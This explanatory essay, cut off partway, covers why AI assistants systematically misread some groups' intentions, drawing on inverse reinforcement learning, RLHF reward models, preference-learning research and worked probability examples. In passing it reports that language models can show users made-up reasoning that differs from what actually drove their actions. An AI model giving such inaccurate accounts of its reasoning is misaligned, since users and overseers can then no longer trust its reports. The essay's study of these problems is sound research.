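# Why AI Systems Misread Some People's Intentions More Than Others'

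## What it means to misread an intention

An AI system that helps people has to work out what they want from what they say and do. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and software assistants, do this whenever someone types a request, relying on mostly unwritten assumptions about how people speak. These assumptions fit some people better than others. When they fit badly, the system misreads the person's intention, and it may keep doing so for everyone who talks the same way.

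For example, an AI office assistant might keep a queue of tasks for several people and sort it by urgency. A user writes, "Whenever you have time, could you check the figures in this contract?" The contract goes to the client at noon, but the assistant treats the opening phrase as information about the deadline and puts the contract last. The user was only being polite. Where she learned to ask for things, people say "whenever you have time" to anyone whose help they need, and they word the request more carefully when the need is greater. A colleague with the same manners would have understood that the request was urgent and opened the contract at once.

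The case is invented, and a good current model might well get it right. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), a paper on implied meaning, reports that some of the strongest models come close to human performance on selected tests, while many others interpret the words literally. Politeness still seems to be difficult for models. In *T-FIX* (2025), experts who checked a model's judgements of politeness trusted it on "please" and "thank you" but much less on indirect or culturally grounded forms. The model's typical mistake there was the opposite of the office assistant's, since it classed hedges like "maybe" and "could you" as polite where the experts often did not. Both mistakes come from giving a phrase one fixed meaning when the meaning depends on who is talking.

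### From values to words, and back

The user in the example cares about keeping her client and about not ordering people around. These are values, meaning what a person cares about beyond the request at hand. Her values and her knowledge of the deadline lead to an intention, which is what she is trying to bring about with this particular message. Here, she wants a checked contract before noon. She then puts that intention into words, which are all the assistant sees. Very different values could have led to the same intention, and she could have worded it in many other ways.

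So the system has to infer a person's wants and beliefs from their words and actions, and it can only do that with some idea of how wants and beliefs lead to words and actions. That idea is the system's human model. The office assistant's human model contained something like "people who say there is no hurry are in no hurry", which is true of many people but false for this user. Researchers call such a mismatch between the human model and the person's real behaviour misspecification.

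A reading of someone's intention can be false for her because of her frame, meaning the concepts, background assumptions and conventions with which she understands a situation and speaks about it. (One part of a frame, the simplified picture of a task that a person uses to plan, has its own formal theory, where it is called a "construal".) Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson give the example of traffic in *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). What honking means and where people may cross the road differ from place to place, so a system that learned traffic in one city can misjudge it in another. The philosopher Iason Gabriel suggests in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that closing the gap between instruction and intention may take a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that let people grasp what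 others imply.

The survey *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) found that researchers use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. The distinction drawn above is close to one in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), where values are what people really care about and goals are often strategies for pursuing them. Similarly, *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic's model Claude should behave, distinguishes between a user's immediate request, her final goals, and standards she would never think to mention, such as not switching to another programming language halfway through. It says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, and someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably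 does not want new content.

In one line of research, engineers write the human model themselves. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goals that would explain what people do, and expresses those goals as a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes. For example, a program might watch a driver take the long way to work every morning and infer that she wants to avoid the toll on the short road. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that any such method must assume something about how preferences produce behaviour, usually that people choose what is best for them, with some random error. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, call this assumption a big limitation when the person is still learning. A driver who is new in town and has not yet found the short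 road behaves just like one who wants to avoid the toll.

Chatbots mostly acquire their human model in training. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides it into the same two parts, preference modelling and fine-tuning. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complain that developers publish very little about their reward models. If most raters prefer a chatbot that takes "no rush" literally, the reward model will learn to score that behaviour highly, and the chatbot will learn to behave that way towards everybody,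 including people who say "no rush" only to be polite.

### Four failures that look alike

A user urgently needs a contract checked, but at noon the assistant still hasn't done it, and she can't tell why. The assistant misread her intention only if it thought she was in no hurry. It may instead have recognized the urgency but declined because a rule bars it from working on legal documents. It may have started on time but checked last month's draft. Or the office may have told it to put managers' requests first, and a manager's report was ahead of hers.

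| What the assistant did | Its answer if someone asks what she wanted | What would have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Misread the request | A check at some point | The words "by noon" |
| Read it rightly and declined | A check by noon | Lifting the rule; a plainer request meets the same refusal |
| Read it rightly and served it badly | A check by noon | Access to the right file |
| Read it rightly and put someone else first | A check by noon | Taking the manager's report out of the queue |

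Changing the circumstances is the more trustworthy of the two tests. Anthropic has found, as a Brookings report notes, that language models can show users made-up reasoning, so an assistant's account of what it understood may not match what drove its actions. Declining and putting someone else first can also be hard to tell apart, because assistants often refuse for somebody else's sake. Anthropic gives the example of an airline that tells its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather, presumably so that nobody takes its remarks as a forecast of delays. The assistant refuses a customer who asks about the weather, but it would answer without the airline's instruction, so the case belongs in the table's last row.

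Engineers who diagnose failed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools) need similar distinctions. The scheme in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) has separate headings for a misunderstood intention, a request that leaves out necessary information, a request beyond the agent's tools, and a block by access controls. *AgentRx* (2026) uses a broader heading, "Intent-Plan Misalignment", which covers misunderstood constraints as well as misunderstood wishes. One case under this heading involves a simulated customer who wanted to drop a garden hose from a larger order. The assistant understood the wish but wrongly believed that the shop's rules allowed it to cancel part of a pending order, and it ended up cancelling everything. Explaining the wish again would not have prevented this, because the mistake was about the rules.

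Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, ran the rewording test on a large scale with email assistants. They had a language model rewrite each request in several styles, and a second model checked that the request itself had not changed. The indirect versions conveyed the request through a hint, a stated need or an observation. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, indirect wording lowered accuracy on questions about an email archive by 3.2 percentage points, from a baseline of 92.8%. On two benchmarks where the assistant had to act, success fell by 22.4 points from 52.7% on one and by 10.7 points from 90.7% on the other. On the first, the agents mostly left out required actions; wrong actions did not become significantly more common. To the user, an omitted action looks the same as a refusal or a request that is low in the queue.

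Chen and colleagues examined 118 wrong answers to the archive questions that the assistant gave with the right email in front of it. The errors caused by rewording stood out from the others because the assistant had misread the request, not because it had declined to answer. It is less clear whether the acting agents misread requests or declined them. On one benchmark, formal wording raised the share of tasks in which the agent did nothing from 0.4% to 12.2%. An agent that did nothing may have failed to recognize a request, or it may have been waiting for a plainer instruction, and counting its actions doesn't show which.

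For *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 adults in China, aged 59 to 84, and collected 249 requests they had for a phone agent. One was "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it", which is a request to turn up the volume. In some of the failures the researchers examined, an agent mistook an indirect request for a question and searched for information. When they rewrote 100 of the requests in plain language that put the action first, one agent's successes rose from 37 to 61 and another's from 23 to 46.

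Better understanding may not explain all of that gain. Rewriting also helped with the 18 requests that were already clear, raising successes from 5 to 9 for one agent and from 3 to 7 for the other. Plain wording apparently makes a task easier to carry out as well as to understand, so the rewording test, used alone, will overcount misreadings. The study's largest class of failures, 36 of the 63 that the researchers reviewed by hand, also combines misread requests with searches for functions that the phone did not offer.

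### Random and systematic error

A systematic misreading recurs in the same direction for people who share a frame, so it does not average out. If the office assistant's errors about urgency were random, and unrelated to who was writing, it would start some tasks too early and others too late. Over a few months the errors would roughly cancel, and they would affect all users about equally. But the assistant always misreads "whenever you have time" in the same direction, so it is late for everyone who uses the phrase as a courtesy. More messages make the error worse, because the assistant takes each one as further evidence that the user seldom has anything urgent.

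Random error cannot mark out a group, because it carries no information about the person it affects. Some groups do suffer more noise than others, as callers on bad phone lines do, but that difference has a lasting cause and is therefore systematic, even if the individual errors follow no pattern. The group need not be a census category and can be defined by how people speak. The assistant's mistake affects a foreigner who has picked up the local manners but not a blunt speaker from the user's home town.

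Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman observed in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) that methods for inferring preferences usually treat people's departures from the best choice as random noise, when they actually come from lasting false beliefs, poor planning and biases. If a steady bias keeps someone from choosing what she prefers, a model that treats her errors as random will infer that she does not prefer it.

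Showing that a system misreads one group more than another requires evidence both that wording changes the outcome and that the group uses the troublesome wording more. Chen and colleagues establish only that wording matters. A machine wrote their variants, and they make no claims about speakers. Zhan and colleagues collected requests from real speakers, about 19% of them indirect, but did not interview younger people. They instead compared the requests with instructions written for another benchmark, none of which were indirect. The claim that phone agents have trouble with the way these older adults talk is well supported. It is plausible that the agents have more trouble with older people than with younger ones, but the study does not test this.

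### Hard cases

The definition assumes that the user has an intention, but she may not have formed one yet. A user who asks for "something nice for the weekend" may not know whether she wants a hotel or a quiet house. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, and on that view she may still be constructing hers. If so, an assistant that books the hotel misreads her by attributing a settled intention to her. It should recognize that she is undecided, and probably ask a question. Her case differs from that of a user who knows exactly what she wants but hasn't said all of it, although a question helps there too.

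Some people's actions conflict with what they say they want. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. An intention belongs to a particular act, so she does intend to smoke this cigarette, and an assistant that orders a packet at her request has read the request correctly. It would misread her values, though, if it concluded that she values smoking above her health. In one of their simulations, a walker chose a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that assumed consistent planning inferred a preference for doughnuts. A model that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café. That is only slightly better than chance, which may be appropriate given that the model had only three choices to learn from.

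Intentions also change during an exchange. Another walker, Alice, sets out for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. "She wants the café" was right until she changed her mind. Whether a system has misread someone therefore depends on what the person intended at the time and what the system could have noticed. If, at nine o'clock, the contract could wait, the assistant was right to put it last. If the client moves the deadline at eleven and the user writes to ask whether there is any news, leaving the contract last is now a misreading. If she writes nothing, the assistant is out of date but has not misread her, because it had no sign of the change.

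### Whose intentions

People often describe the aim of AI alignment as making systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that this description doesn't specify whose intentions or values. He treats conflict among the people a system serves or affects as a source of misalignment separate from a badly specified objective. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise asks whether developers should consider only the user or also other people's preferences and well-being. Prabhakaran and colleagues list failing to understand a dialect and violating a community's values as separate cultural harms.

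Understanding what people mean is a separate problem from deciding whose work comes first, and solving one does not solve the other. If the office assistant understood everyone perfectly, it would know that the user and the manager both need their work by noon. But if it had time for only one of them, knowing more about what they meant would not tell it which to choose. If the office instead decided that the user's urgent work always comes first, the assistant would still put her contract last as long as it took "whenever you have time" literally. Whether a misreading also wrongs the person is a further, moral question.

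## Why words and behaviour do not settle what a person wants

The office assistant misread "whenever you have time" because its human model did not fit the user. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued that watching a person, for however long, is never enough by itself to correct such a model. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, before today's chatbots, but its argument applies to any system that infers what people want from what they do, including what they say.

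### Wants and ways of choosing

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person in terms of a policy, a reward function and a planner. Her policy, π, is what she does in every possible situation. Her reward function, R, scores each action in each situation and represents what she wants. Her planner, p, is the procedure that turns wants into actions, so it contains all her skill, false beliefs and biases. Feeding the reward function into the planner produces the policy, written p(R) = π. An observer sees the policy and wants to know the reward function.

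To make the observer's job as easy as possible, they assume it already knows her whole policy and how the world works. It can predict everything she does, so further observation would add nothing. It still can't recover R, because her behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. Even a wish for every contract to be late fits what she does if her planner outputs that same behaviour whatever reward function it receives.

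A system that acts on a wrong guess about what a person wants can do a lot of damage. Regret measures that damage as the gap between the best outcome the system could have achieved and the one it did achieve, judged by the person's real reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever the system does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour gives it at least half of the worst possible regret.

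They also give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house, and only four tens would beat her. Bob has been betting as if he had them. Alice calls, matching his bet and ending the hand. If she wants money, she has worked out from the cards that four tens are unlikely. But she may be romantically interested in Bob and hoping to flatter him by letting him win big. If so, she has judged from his manner that he does have the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites for this hand, but both lead her to call.

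### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Some absurd explanations are nearly as simple as possible by this measure. For example, the user might want nothing and just behave as she does, she might want at every moment to do exactly what she is doing, or she might want to avoid exactly that and always pick the worst action. Each of these explanations can be written as a copy of her policy plus a few lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter, because any planner and reward that fit her behaviour can together generate her policy.

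Another rival explanation looks less absurd. It puts a minus sign in front of both the correct planner and the correct reward, and so describes a person as wanting the opposite of what she really wants and being consistently bad at getting it. In the office, this would be a user who wants the contract to miss its deadline but is so bad at delaying it that she keeps asking someone to check it. This explanation predicts everything she does and is hardly longer than the true one.

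The last step is the claim that a sensible explanation, one that people would accept as a fair account of her wants and weaknesses, is longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann do not claim to have proved this conjecture. Their main reason for it is that a sensible account has to describe biases in detail. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would need to state its strength for each product. It would also have to classify this effect as a mistake, but not classify paying more for better chocolate as one.

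"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that a system needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The system cannot learn these assumptions from observation alone. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

### Where the argument is open to doubt

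The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. A sensible account of a person is complicated, but so is her behaviour, and the question is whether some other program generates that behaviour in fewer lines. People act as they do partly because they want things and make mistakes, so a program that includes wants and mistakes might be the shortest. It would also contain information that a bare record of her actions lacks, but that doesn't make it longer than the record. The argument may also prove too much. Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions, and few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics, even though absurd splits exist there too, such as having no laws and a "starting condition" that lists everything that ever happens.

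The point about the minus sign holds despite this objection. Even if the sensible account were the shortest of all, its negative would be only a few symbols longer, and how many would depend on the programming language.

Nobody would take these planners seriously, but excluding them is already a normative assumption. A weak assumption is enough to exclude the particular ones above, but similar ones remain, such as those that combine one absurd explanation for some situations with a different one for the rest. Assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want excludes many more, including the negative one. This is probably true of most people most of the time, but a system that relies on it still needs some idea of what "fairly good" looks like, which may differ from person to person.

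Another objection is that an observer may have more to go on than behaviour. If Alice were a program, an observer could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, provided the observer knows what the variables stand for. Working out the equivalent for a brain is itself a hard problem.

Asking a user what she wants often helps, but her answer is also behaviour that the assistant has to interpret. A user who writes "whenever you have time" out of politeness may reply "no, no hurry at all" when the assistant asks whether the matter is urgent, even if it is. Her reply settles the question only if the assistant knows how she answers such questions.

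It is also doubtful that people have anything like a reward function. The best account of a human brain might have many parts, none of which is simply what the person wants. In that case, there would be no true split between wants and the rest of the brain to discover. Normative assumptions would be even more necessary, because someone would have to decide which parts a helpful system should respect.

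I take the conjecture to be unsettled and the need for assumptions to be real.

Systematic misreading enters through the source of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that judgements about reasonable behaviour vary between cultures. They cite a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. An account of what someone wants therefore partly reflects the background of whoever gives it, so a system that takes its assumptions from one group will probably read that group best.

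### A worked example

The office assistant's assumption about politeness comes down to two probabilities. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that half of all requests are urgent, and that the assistant expects "whenever you have time" in 10% of urgent requests and 60% of the others. When it sees the phrase, it applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

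0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.05 / 0.35 ≈ 14%

So the system classifies the request as probably not urgent. But the user comes from an indirect-speaking community, where people use the phrase in 60% of their urgent requests and 30% of the others. The correct probability that her request is urgent is 0.30 / 0.45, or about 67%.

Suppose she adds another polite phrase, such as "no rush at all", with the same probabilities as the first and independent of it given whether the request is urgent. The assistant's estimate falls to 2.7%, while the right answer rises to 80%. Each phrase divides the assistant's odds of urgency by six when it should double them. A third phrase would take the assistant to 0.5% and the right answer to 89%. More evidence makes the error worse because the assistant treats each phrase as a sign that the request is not urgent, when from her it is a sign that it is.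 If the assistant misjudged only the strength of the evidence, each phrase would still move its estimate in the right direction.

In practice, a system would learn such probabilities from data. Suppose it learns from 10,000 messages, 5% from the indirect-speaking community and the rest from people who fit the original assumption. Suppose also that nothing in the data shows who belongs to which group.

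| Sender | Messages with the phrase | Urgent ones among them | Right answer | Learned answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3,325 | 475 | 14% | 17.6% |
| Indirect speakers | 225 | 150 | 67% | 17.6% |
| Everyone | 3,550 | 625 | 17.6% | 17.6% |

The learned answer is correct on average but badly wrong for the minority, the indirect speakers. If the assistant treats every message with the phrase as able to wait, it will be right 82% of the time overall but only 33% of the time for indirect speakers. Telling the two groups apart perfectly would raise overall accuracy by about two percentage points, so a developer who tracks only overall accuracy has little reason to look for the problem. More data of the same kind would only make the system's estimate that 17.6% of these messages cannot wait more precise.

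The assistant can learn little about whether a person speaks indirectly from how often she uses the phrase. Indirect speakers use it in 45% of their messages and others in 35%. With frequency alone, the assistant would typically need around 140 messages from her to raise the probability that she is an indirect speaker from 5% to 50%. Finding out what she meant is far more informative. If two of her urgent requests turn out to have contained the phrase, the probability rises to 65%.

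Knowing who belongs to the community doesn't solve the problem if its members have contributed very little data. Suppose the system has only nine of their messages with the phrase, six of them urgent. A cautious designer would blend the rate from those nine messages with the general rate. If the general rate counts for as much as 50 messages, the blended estimate is 25%. This is a sensible precaution against noise, but it keeps the estimate for the minority close to the majority's rate.

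Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, list differences in preferences and confounding by user-specific factors among the persistent challenges in training reward models. Confounding occurs when an unrecorded factor influences both of the things a model is learning to connect. In the example, membership of the community affects both how often people use the phrase and how often it accompanies an urgent request. Real communities may differ much less than these invented ones, in which case the pooled answer would be somewhat inaccurate for the minority but still in the right direction.

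### When small errors stay small

The assistant's model of human behaviour was badly wrong about the indirect speakers. No such model will ever be perfect, so it matters whether slight errors can do as much harm. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) compares what a person would really do, given her reward function, with what a system assumes she would do. It measures the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The system chooses the reward function that makes the observed actions most likely under its assumptions.

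A mathematical proof shows that even an arbitrarily small gap between a person's behaviour and a system's model of it can be enough to ruin the system's inference about what she wants. When people can choose from a continuous range of actions, there is always some possible person who behaves almost exactly as the system assumes, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half of its largest possible value. The proof deliberately constructs such a person, who departs from the assumed model only by strongly favouring the exact actions that appear in the data. Those actions are a tiny part of everything she might do, but they are the only ones the system observes.

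Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice. This seems right for individual quirks, but it is less clear for conventions of speech, because a community may behave like everyone else in nearly all respects and differ only in the few phrases that an assistant uses to judge urgency.

Under stronger assumptions, they could put a limit on the error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average gap between the real and assumed behaviour

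This requires both the real and the assumed behaviour to be "strongly log-concave" in the reward, and c measures how strongly. Roughly, once raising a reward starts to make an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. The condition can fail even in simple situations. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

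Their experiments fit the optimistic result. In small mazes, they simulated people who underestimated the risk of slipping or cared too little about the future. In a game about landing a spacecraft, they also recorded ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these players, then shifted the assumed human model in steps from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The inferred reward, which in this game was the position of the landing pad, became more accurate as the model improved, and no small mismatch caused a large error in the inferred reward.

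This is good evidence that improving a human model usually helps, but Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single reward function, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. They also merged the ten players into one imitated player, so the experiment can't show what happens to someone who plays differently from the rest. The average error can be small even when the error for a minority is large. In the urgency example, the original assumption fits the majority exactly, so its average error over all users is only a twentieth of its error for the indirect speakers.

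### Options the person never had

A human model also includes assumptions about what else a person could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. She hasn't noticed that the shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

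Something similar can happen in the office. If the assistant has an "urgent" button that a new user doesn't know about, it may take her failure to press it as evidence that her request can wait. (Inferring which options a person noticed is a problem of its own, and part of inferring her construal.)

Freedman and colleagues simulated people who chose the best route they knew across a grid with lava in it. A robot then inferred what they wanted using an incorrect list of the routes they could have taken. The table gives the robot's average regret, which here means how much worse it did than it would have done with the correct list. A negative number means the mistake helped.

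| Routes the robot thinks the person had | Did the person have the best route? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of her real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All her real options and some extra | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of her real options and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| All her real options and some extra | No | 0.228 |
| Some of her real options and some extra | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so many of these mistakes made no difference. A few cases with very high regret account for the high average in the last row, where the largest regret was 24.7. Such cases can occur when the person's choice is the worst one on the robot's list. In one case, she takes a long route through lava because the only other route she knows is slightly worse. The robot assumes she could have taken a shorter and safer route, so it concludes that she likes both lava and long routes, when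 she actually dislikes both.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume too many options rather than too few, since this makes the case in the last row less likely. In their simulation, assuming extra options helped slightly when the person knew the best route but did some harm when she didn't, as with the peanut shopper and the new office user. The approach would therefore give the worst readings to people who know a system least well. The lists in the simulation were mostly random, so the averages don't show how common each mistake is among real people.

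### Learning the biases instead

A system that assumes the wrong bias when interpreting a person's behaviour can be dangerous. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) discusses a student who starts writing a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A system that wrongly attributed the delay to her overvaluing the present might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that she can write it again. A system might be able to avoid such mistakes by learning people's biases from data.

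Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner, using simulated people with various biases who crossed small grids. They knew from Armstrong and Mindermann that data alone would not be enough, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and added one further assumption that varied by version of the method. One version was told what the person wanted in some tasks, much as the office assistant might find out afterwards which requests had been urgent. Another started with a planner that made the best choices and adjusted it to fit the data.

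Each method's score was the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred wants. Across twelve kinds of simulated people, the version with known wants scored 89.5% and the version that began from good planning scored 86.4%. Assuming that everyone chose perfectly gave a score of 67.0%, and allowing for random error raised it to 79.7%.

When Shah and colleagues removed the good starting point without replacing it, the score fell to 2.6% for every kind of person, as one would expect if the network had learned to copy people's behaviour and ignore what they wanted. Yet for people who chose perfectly, this version predicted moves in new grids better than any other, with 72.4% accuracy against 63.6% for the version with the good starting point. The network closely resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that produces the same behaviour whatever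 wish it receives.

Learning a planner can also reduce accuracy. An exact planner scored 98.1% on people who chose perfectly, against 86.9% for the learned version with known wants, and Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a neural network far outweighs the benefit of learning biases. Their full results favour learning more than that conclusion suggests. The exact planner scored only 8.7% on people who chose with random error, and 71.9% on average. It did better on people close to its assumptions and far worse on some of the others. All of these people were simulated, so we don't yet know how well the method would handle real human biases.

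### The same problem in language models

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument and the experiments with mazes, games and simulated people date from 2017 to 2022. More recent studies have found related problems in the comparisons that train language models. A standard reward model assumes that the chance of a rater preferring one answer depends only on how much better it is. If raters split evenly, the reward model treats the answers as equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that one answer may be much better in a way that raters find hard to notice. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a vote are

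default + attention × difference in value

where the default covers things like a liking for familiar formats. Halving the attention and doubling the difference leaves every vote unchanged. Without further assumptions, then, votes alone cannot reveal how much of a result comes from value, attention or default. Attention and defaults play the same role here as the planner does in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

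Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most raters are right about every pair. Suppose A is the best of three answers but has an unfamiliar format, so it wins only 55% of its comparisons with B and 55% with C. B and C look alike apart from an obvious flaw in C, so B beats C 90% of the time. These numbers are invented, but Xing gives an example with the same structure. If each pair gets the same number of votes, a standard reward model ranks answers by their total share of wins, a rule related to the Borda count in voting. A's shares add up to 1.10 and B's to 1.35, so B comes first. An answer that suits people with an uncommon frame could lose this way if most raters have trouble seeing what is good about it.

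Xing also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. Preference strengths between pairs of models did not add up as they would if each model had a single score, and sampling noise could not explain the mismatch. This fits the attention account, but voters with different tastes could also produce it. In a separate dataset of perceptual comparisons, response times and gaze contained information about the size of a difference that the choices did not.

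*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* provides more direct evidence that reward models latch on to surface features.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language models that grade other models' answers. These systems favoured structured answers 89.5% of the time and wordy ones 60.1% of the time. Across all the features studied, their preferences conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. Because the comparison is with a majority, it shows that these systems misjudge people in general, but not whether they misjudge some groups more.

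According to *From Weights to Words* (2026), training adjusts a model's internal weights until it fits people's choices, but nothing in that process restricts the model to conclusions a person would find reasonable. This resembles the argument that normative assumptions are needed. The paper proposes describing preferences along dimensions with plain-language labels, and reports that this improved preference learning in two experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 participants and one on films with 449.

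*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gave language models personas with set priorities and tried to infer those priorities from how the models played games. Estimating the models' preferences and their imperfections in decision-making together generally predicted new choices better than assuming that the models acted optimally on their assigned priorities. It also did better than keeping those priorities fixed and adjusting only how precisely the models followed them.

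The researchers had set the models' priorities themselves, so they knew the intended answer, which nobody does with a human user. Even so, they could not say for certain why the estimates sometimes differed from it. The models may have turned their instructions into choices in different ways, the games may not have distinguished well between priorities, or the researchers may have assumed the wrong model of decision-making.

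## When a person and a machine picture the situation differently

In Freedman and colleagues' example, the robot inferred that the shopper liked flashy packaging because it assumed she had seen the cheaper peanuts. It could have avoided this mistake by considering that she might have missed them. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes how a system can do this by inferring what a person wants and how she pictures her situation at the same time.

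In their example, another Alice is walking through a city to get a coffee. She much prefers a small bakery to a fast-food shop where she has to queue and overpay. But the bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food shop. An observer who knows it is unlocked, and assumes that she does too, concludes that she prefers the fast-food shop.

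In their theory of construals, published in 2022, the cognitive scientist Mark Ho and colleagues propose that people simplify their picture of a task to save mental effort, leaving out details that make little difference to the plan. For example, a driver overtaking a car has to think about that car and any car in the passing lane, but she can ignore one parked at the roadside. Alice, however, leaves out an open door, even though it matters greatly to her plan.

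### Inferring the wish and the picture together

Standard inverse reinforcement learning uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each reward function R is, given what the person did:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(R) is the probability of R before the system has seen anything. To calculate P(behaviour | R), the system also needs to know which actions lead where. The standard method uses the true answer, T, and so assumes that Alice knows which doors open. The joint method replaces T with T′, the situation as she construes it, and treats T′ as unknown too:

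P(R, T′ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, T′) × P(R, T′)

The numbers in this example are invented. Before Alice sets out, she is equally likely to prefer the bakery or the fast-food shop. Someone who knows about the passage goes to the shop she likes less 5% of the time, perhaps because she is in a hurry. Someone who doesn't know about it can only reach the fast-food shop. Alice goes to the fast-food shop. If the system assumes that everyone knows about the passage, it puts the probability that she prefers the bakery at 5%. Now suppose the system instead allows a 70% chance that she doesn't know about the passage, whichever shop she prefers.

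| She prefers | Knows the passage? | Probability before | Chance of going to fast food | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1% |
| Bakery | No | 0.35 | 1 | 41% |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.15 | 0.95 | 17% |
| Fast food | No | 0.35 | 1 | 41% |

The two bakery rows add up to 42%, which is too low to conclude that Alice prefers the bakery. That is reasonable on this evidence, because people who go to fast-food shops often do like fast food. On her preference, the joint method only keeps the system from assigning high confidence to something false, but it also raises the probability that she doesn't know about the passage from 70% to 82%.

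If Alice makes the same trip ten times, the standard method puts the chance that she prefers the bakery at about one in six trillion. The joint method puts it at 44%, slightly higher than before, because someone who knew both shops would probably have gone to the other one by now.

Seeing Alice in a different situation helps. Suppose the courtyard has a gate that everyone can see, and that it is open on Saturdays. The system watches her go to the fast-food shop on two weekdays and to the bakery on Saturday. The standard method counts this as two choices against one and gives a 5% probability that she prefers the bakery. The joint method gives the weekday trips little weight, because she may have had no choice, and puts the probability at 93%.

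These results depend on the 70%. If the system had learned from people who mostly grew up in the neighbourhood, it might allow only a 10% chance that a walker doesn't know the passage. After one weekday trip, it would then estimate a 13% probability that she prefers the bakery. That might be a fair estimate for a walker picked at random, but it is consistently too low for newcomers. Rane and colleagues mention people who are eligible for government aid and don't apply because they have never heard of it. A system that mistakes this for a lack of interest may misread the people who need the aid most.

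### Testing the joint method

In their simulations, Rane and colleagues replaced the city with small mazes. Each maze had a pink goal, a yellow goal and some blue blocks. A few squares in the blocks were a lighter blue, and a walker could pass through these "notches". Some simulated walkers took the notches into account, while others treated every block as solid. Combining these two construals with a preference for either the pink or the yellow goal gave four kinds of walker, and each walked through three mazes.

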